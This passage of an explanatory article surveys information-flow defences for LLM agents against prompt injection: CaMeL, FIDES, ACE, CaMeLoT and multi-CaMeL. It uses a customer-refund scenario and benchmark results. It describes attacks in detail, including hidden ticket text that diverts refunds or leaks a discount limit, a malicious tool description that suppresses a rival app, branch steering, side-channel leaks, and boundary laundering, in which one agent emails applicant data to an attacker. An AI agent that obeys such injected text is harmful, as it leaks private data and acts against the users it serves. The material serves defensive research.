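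*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. When a program combines two values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A text that draws on a trusted and an untrusted document is therefore untrusted, and a summary of a secret record remains secret.

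#### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. The privileged model is the planner. It sees the user's request and the tool descriptions but never the data that tools return. The quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. For Ana's request, the planner might write this program before anyone opens the ticket:

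```
ticket = read_ticket(812)
record = read_account(77)
refund(amount=120, to=original_card)
text   = quarantined_model("Write a confirmation", ticket, record)
send_email(to=record.email, body=text)
```

The design then works as follows:

1. The planner writes the program in a restricted form of Python and has no further part in the run.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the ticket and the record as variables and attaches a label to each.
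3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and the record and returns the text of the confirmation. The interpreter stores this as another variable, with a label that depends on both sources.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call.

The program contains no line that reads an invoice or sends a contract, so hidden text in the ticket cannot cause either. The hidden text also cannot divert the refund, because the amount comes from Ana's request and the destination comes from the payment service's records. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the run can follow only the paths in a plan determined by trusted information.

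The leaked note is still possible under this separation. The quarantined model reads the hidden text together with the discount limit, so it may write the limit into the confirmation, which the program then sends as planned. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain that CaMeL needs labels because keeping the planner away from untrusted data does not stop an attacker from changing the data in a correctly chosen call.

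#### The leaked note under labels

CaMeL's labels record a value's sources and its permitted readers. A text that draws on the ticket and the record may go only to people who may read both:

readers(text) = readers(ticket) ∩ readers(record)

If only staff may read record 77, only staff may read the confirmation. A policy that compares an email's recipient with the permitted readers of its body then refuses to send it to the customer. The check works without knowing whether the text contains the discount limit, so it also refuses a harmless confirmation. The outcome depends on which data the program passes to the quarantined model and on how the company has labelled it:

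| Data the quarantined model receives | Permitted readers of the confirmation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket and the whole record, labelled for staff only | Staff | Refused, with or without the limit |
| The ticket and the customer's name, labelled for staff and the customer | Staff and the customer | Sent, and cannot contain the limit |
| The ticket and the whole record, with no restriction on the discount field | Staff and the customer | Sent, and may contain the limit |

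The second arrangement is the useful one. It requires a separate label for each field of the record, so that the restriction on the discount limit does not also apply to the customer's name and email address. It also requires a planner that passes on only the fields the confirmation needs. If the planner passes on too much, the labels prevent a leak by making the task fail, and Ana can notice and correct the failure.

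Labels work less well when the task requires disclosure. If Ana asks the assistant to offer the customer the largest discount allowed, the reply depends on the discount limit, so the policy will block it. Someone then has to provide a trusted step that declassifies data, giving its output a less restrictive label than its input. In Agenra's report example, application code selects the approved fields of the private report and marks the result as public. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that changing a label does not remove secret content, so the protection depends on whether that code selects the right fields.

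They also found that a public label alone was not enough, because their original policy let the agent send Alice any public text, including an attacker's. They added a rule that the email's body must come from the step that selects the fields. An attacker's text could still pass through that step and use up the single permission to release a record, so they added another rule that the step's input must come from the call that reads the report.

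### FIDES and ACE

CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads any data. FIDES, the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), instead lets the planner choose its calls as it goes and labels whatever enters the planner's context. If the planner reads ticket 812 directly, its context becomes untrusted, and a policy can refuse any refund it proposes from then on. To avoid this, FIDES can store selected results in variables hidden from the planner, as CaMeL does. The planner can then respond to harmless results without reading risky ones.

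On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted injections, FIDES completed a wide range of tasks with a modest loss compared to agents without such protection. Its guarantee covers data that the agent copies or transforms into an output (explicit secrecy), but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes.

CaMeL's planner trusts tool descriptions, even though an attacker may have written one of them. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) addresses this danger and demonstrates it on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation. A user with two fare apps installed asked for a taxi fare. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out the other app, and the planner followed it, so the user saw only the attacker's fare.

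ACE prevents this in three stages. An abstract planner reads only the user's request and writes a program that uses hypothetical tools, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. A concrete planner then matches each hypothetical tool to an installed app, judging every possible match separately so that one app's description cannot exclude another app. Finally, ACE runs the program with each app in its own isolated environment.

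ACE also checks how data would flow through the whole program before any app starts. If a plan would send record 77 to an outside translation app that isn't allowed to receive it, ACE rejects the plan before any app reads the record. In tests, ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a standard set of injection attacks. But a planner that has never seen the company's tools may include steps that none of them can perform, such as a refund without the approval code that the payment service requires.

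| | CaMeL | FIDES | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner reads | The request and tool descriptions | The request and any results it may see | The request only |
| When the plan is fixed | Before any tool runs | Never: the planner chooses each step in turn | Before the system considers installed apps |
| When the software checks data flow | Before each call | Before each call | Before the run |

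CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds an advance check to CaMeL. CaMeL's policies concern the current call, so they are not well suited to rules about a whole run, such as "send no confirmation before the refund". CaMeLoT translates the planner's program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can write a better program. The check treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs. Each check covers a single program, so forty separate programs with one refund each would all pass, and the company would still need its running total of refunds.

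### What these designs cannot do

#### Tasks that depend on what the ticket says

If Ana writes only "deal with ticket 812", the planner has to write its program without knowing whether the customer wants a refund, a replacement or an apology. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failed tasks under CaMeL failed because the planner had to commit to a program before it saw the data. An ordinary agent would have added a step after reading a result.

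The planner can prepare several branches, for example a refund if the quarantined model classifies the complaint as being about a faulty product, and an apology otherwise. The hidden text can then influence which branch runs, so the company could pay a refund it does not owe. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, because the planner wrote both branches.

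A fixed program also cannot detect that a result doesn't match the request. In some of the tests, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or similar dates, which the program then used.

#### Wrong values in permitted fields

A plan can be correct and still act on a false value. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address and sends a message to that address. Someone who posts in the channel can try to make the model extract their own address instead. A policy that blocks every recipient from an untrusted source would prevent this, but would also block Bob's real address.

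The company can often take the value from a better source. Agenra, for example, can require that an address come from a particular directory. But some facts exist only in the ticket. If the customer falsely writes that the product arrived broken, the label correctly marks the claim as the customer's but cannot show whether it is true.

#### Labels that someone has to assign

The designs enforce labels but do not assign them. A person or a program has to mark the discount limit and every other sensitive field as internal, in every system the assistant reads. The company must also describe in advance what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to every tool in their tests, because the planner writes code for results it never sees. They consider this a modest, one-time task, which is plausible for a refund desk with a few tools but less so for a company with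 hundreds.

#### Leaks that the labels miss

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Consider this fragment:

```
answer = "no"
if discount_limit > 10:
    answer = "yes"
```

If the limit is 8%, the second assignment never runs, and the interpreter may leave "no" labelled as public. Anyone who reads that value learns that the limit is at most 10%. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit this criticism of CaMeL to Garby and colleagues and acknowledge that their own extension has the same flaw.

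Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three further routes. A loop that runs once for each unit of a secret number reveals that number in the access logs. An error that occurs only under a secret condition reveals whether the condition holds, and a program's running time can also depend on a secret. An attacker who can only write tickets would find these routes hard to use, because the planner writes the program from Ana's request. Tallam and Miller point out that this assumes the request is harmless. An employee who pastes a paragraph from a phishing email into the chat gives the attacker's words directly to the planner.

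They also note that CaMeL does not inspect the text it shows the user. A summary of ticket 812 could repeat the hidden instructions, and Ana might carry them out herself. Tallam and Miller recommend screening requests and auditing outputs. Both measures rely on recognising suspicious text, so they would reduce the number of attacks but not give the kind of guarantee CaMeL aims for.

### Labels across several agents

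CaMeL's design assumes a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a group of agents is not safe even if each of them runs CaMeL.

The test system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. The user asked it to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. Hidden text in the database contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address. The database agent returned the records, and the orchestrator had them summarised. Neither agent's planner saw the hidden text, and both agents followed their original programs. The orchestrator then put the summary, which included the hidden text, into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so its planner trusted the hidden text and added a line that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

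Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted as it crosses from one agent to another. It would happen at Ana's company if her assistant sent a refund sub-agent the instruction "Issue the refund described here" with a summary of ticket 812 pasted in.

Running CaMeL in each agent stops attacks that need to change the plan of an agent that handles untrusted data correctly. The OMNI-LEAK attack failed in all five trials because text in the public data could not add a query to the database agent's program. Five trials is a small sample, but the result follows from CaMeL's design.

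Their extension, multi-CaMeL, closes the remaining gap by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planner, and the interpreter rejects it if it depends on a tool's output. All data that depends on tool output travels separately as labelled variables, which the receiving planner can use in its program without seeing their contents. The assistant would have to write "Refund the given amount to the original card" and pass the amount as a variable.

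They tested this on AgentDojo's tasks after dividing the tools among two to four specialised agents. Each of five models faced 949 injected cases in each configuration:

| Configuration | Average share of attacks that succeeded | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | 0.0% to 36.1% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.0% to 0.5% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In each agent, every attack that succeeded against CaMeL was a case of boundary laundering. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is small, partly because the benchmark's attacks were not written to exploit that weakness. GPT-5.5 resisted all of the benchmark's attacks without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues rightly do not conclude that it is immune, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

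Most of the loss in completed tasks comes from CaMeL itself. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models seem to write programs that cover more of the cases that come up.

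The guarantee applies to agents arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from only one other. It does not yet extend to agents that share memory or message each other freely. The tests also ran without data policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that they left policies out because a failure of control-flow integrity is enough to show that CaMeL's protection does not carry over to several agents, and because results with policies would depend on which ones they chose. Without a policy, a refund sub-agent that received record 77 as a variable could still write the discount limit into the customer's email. Multi-CaMeL carries the labels needed for a policy to block that email, but Ana's company would have to write the policy and label the field.
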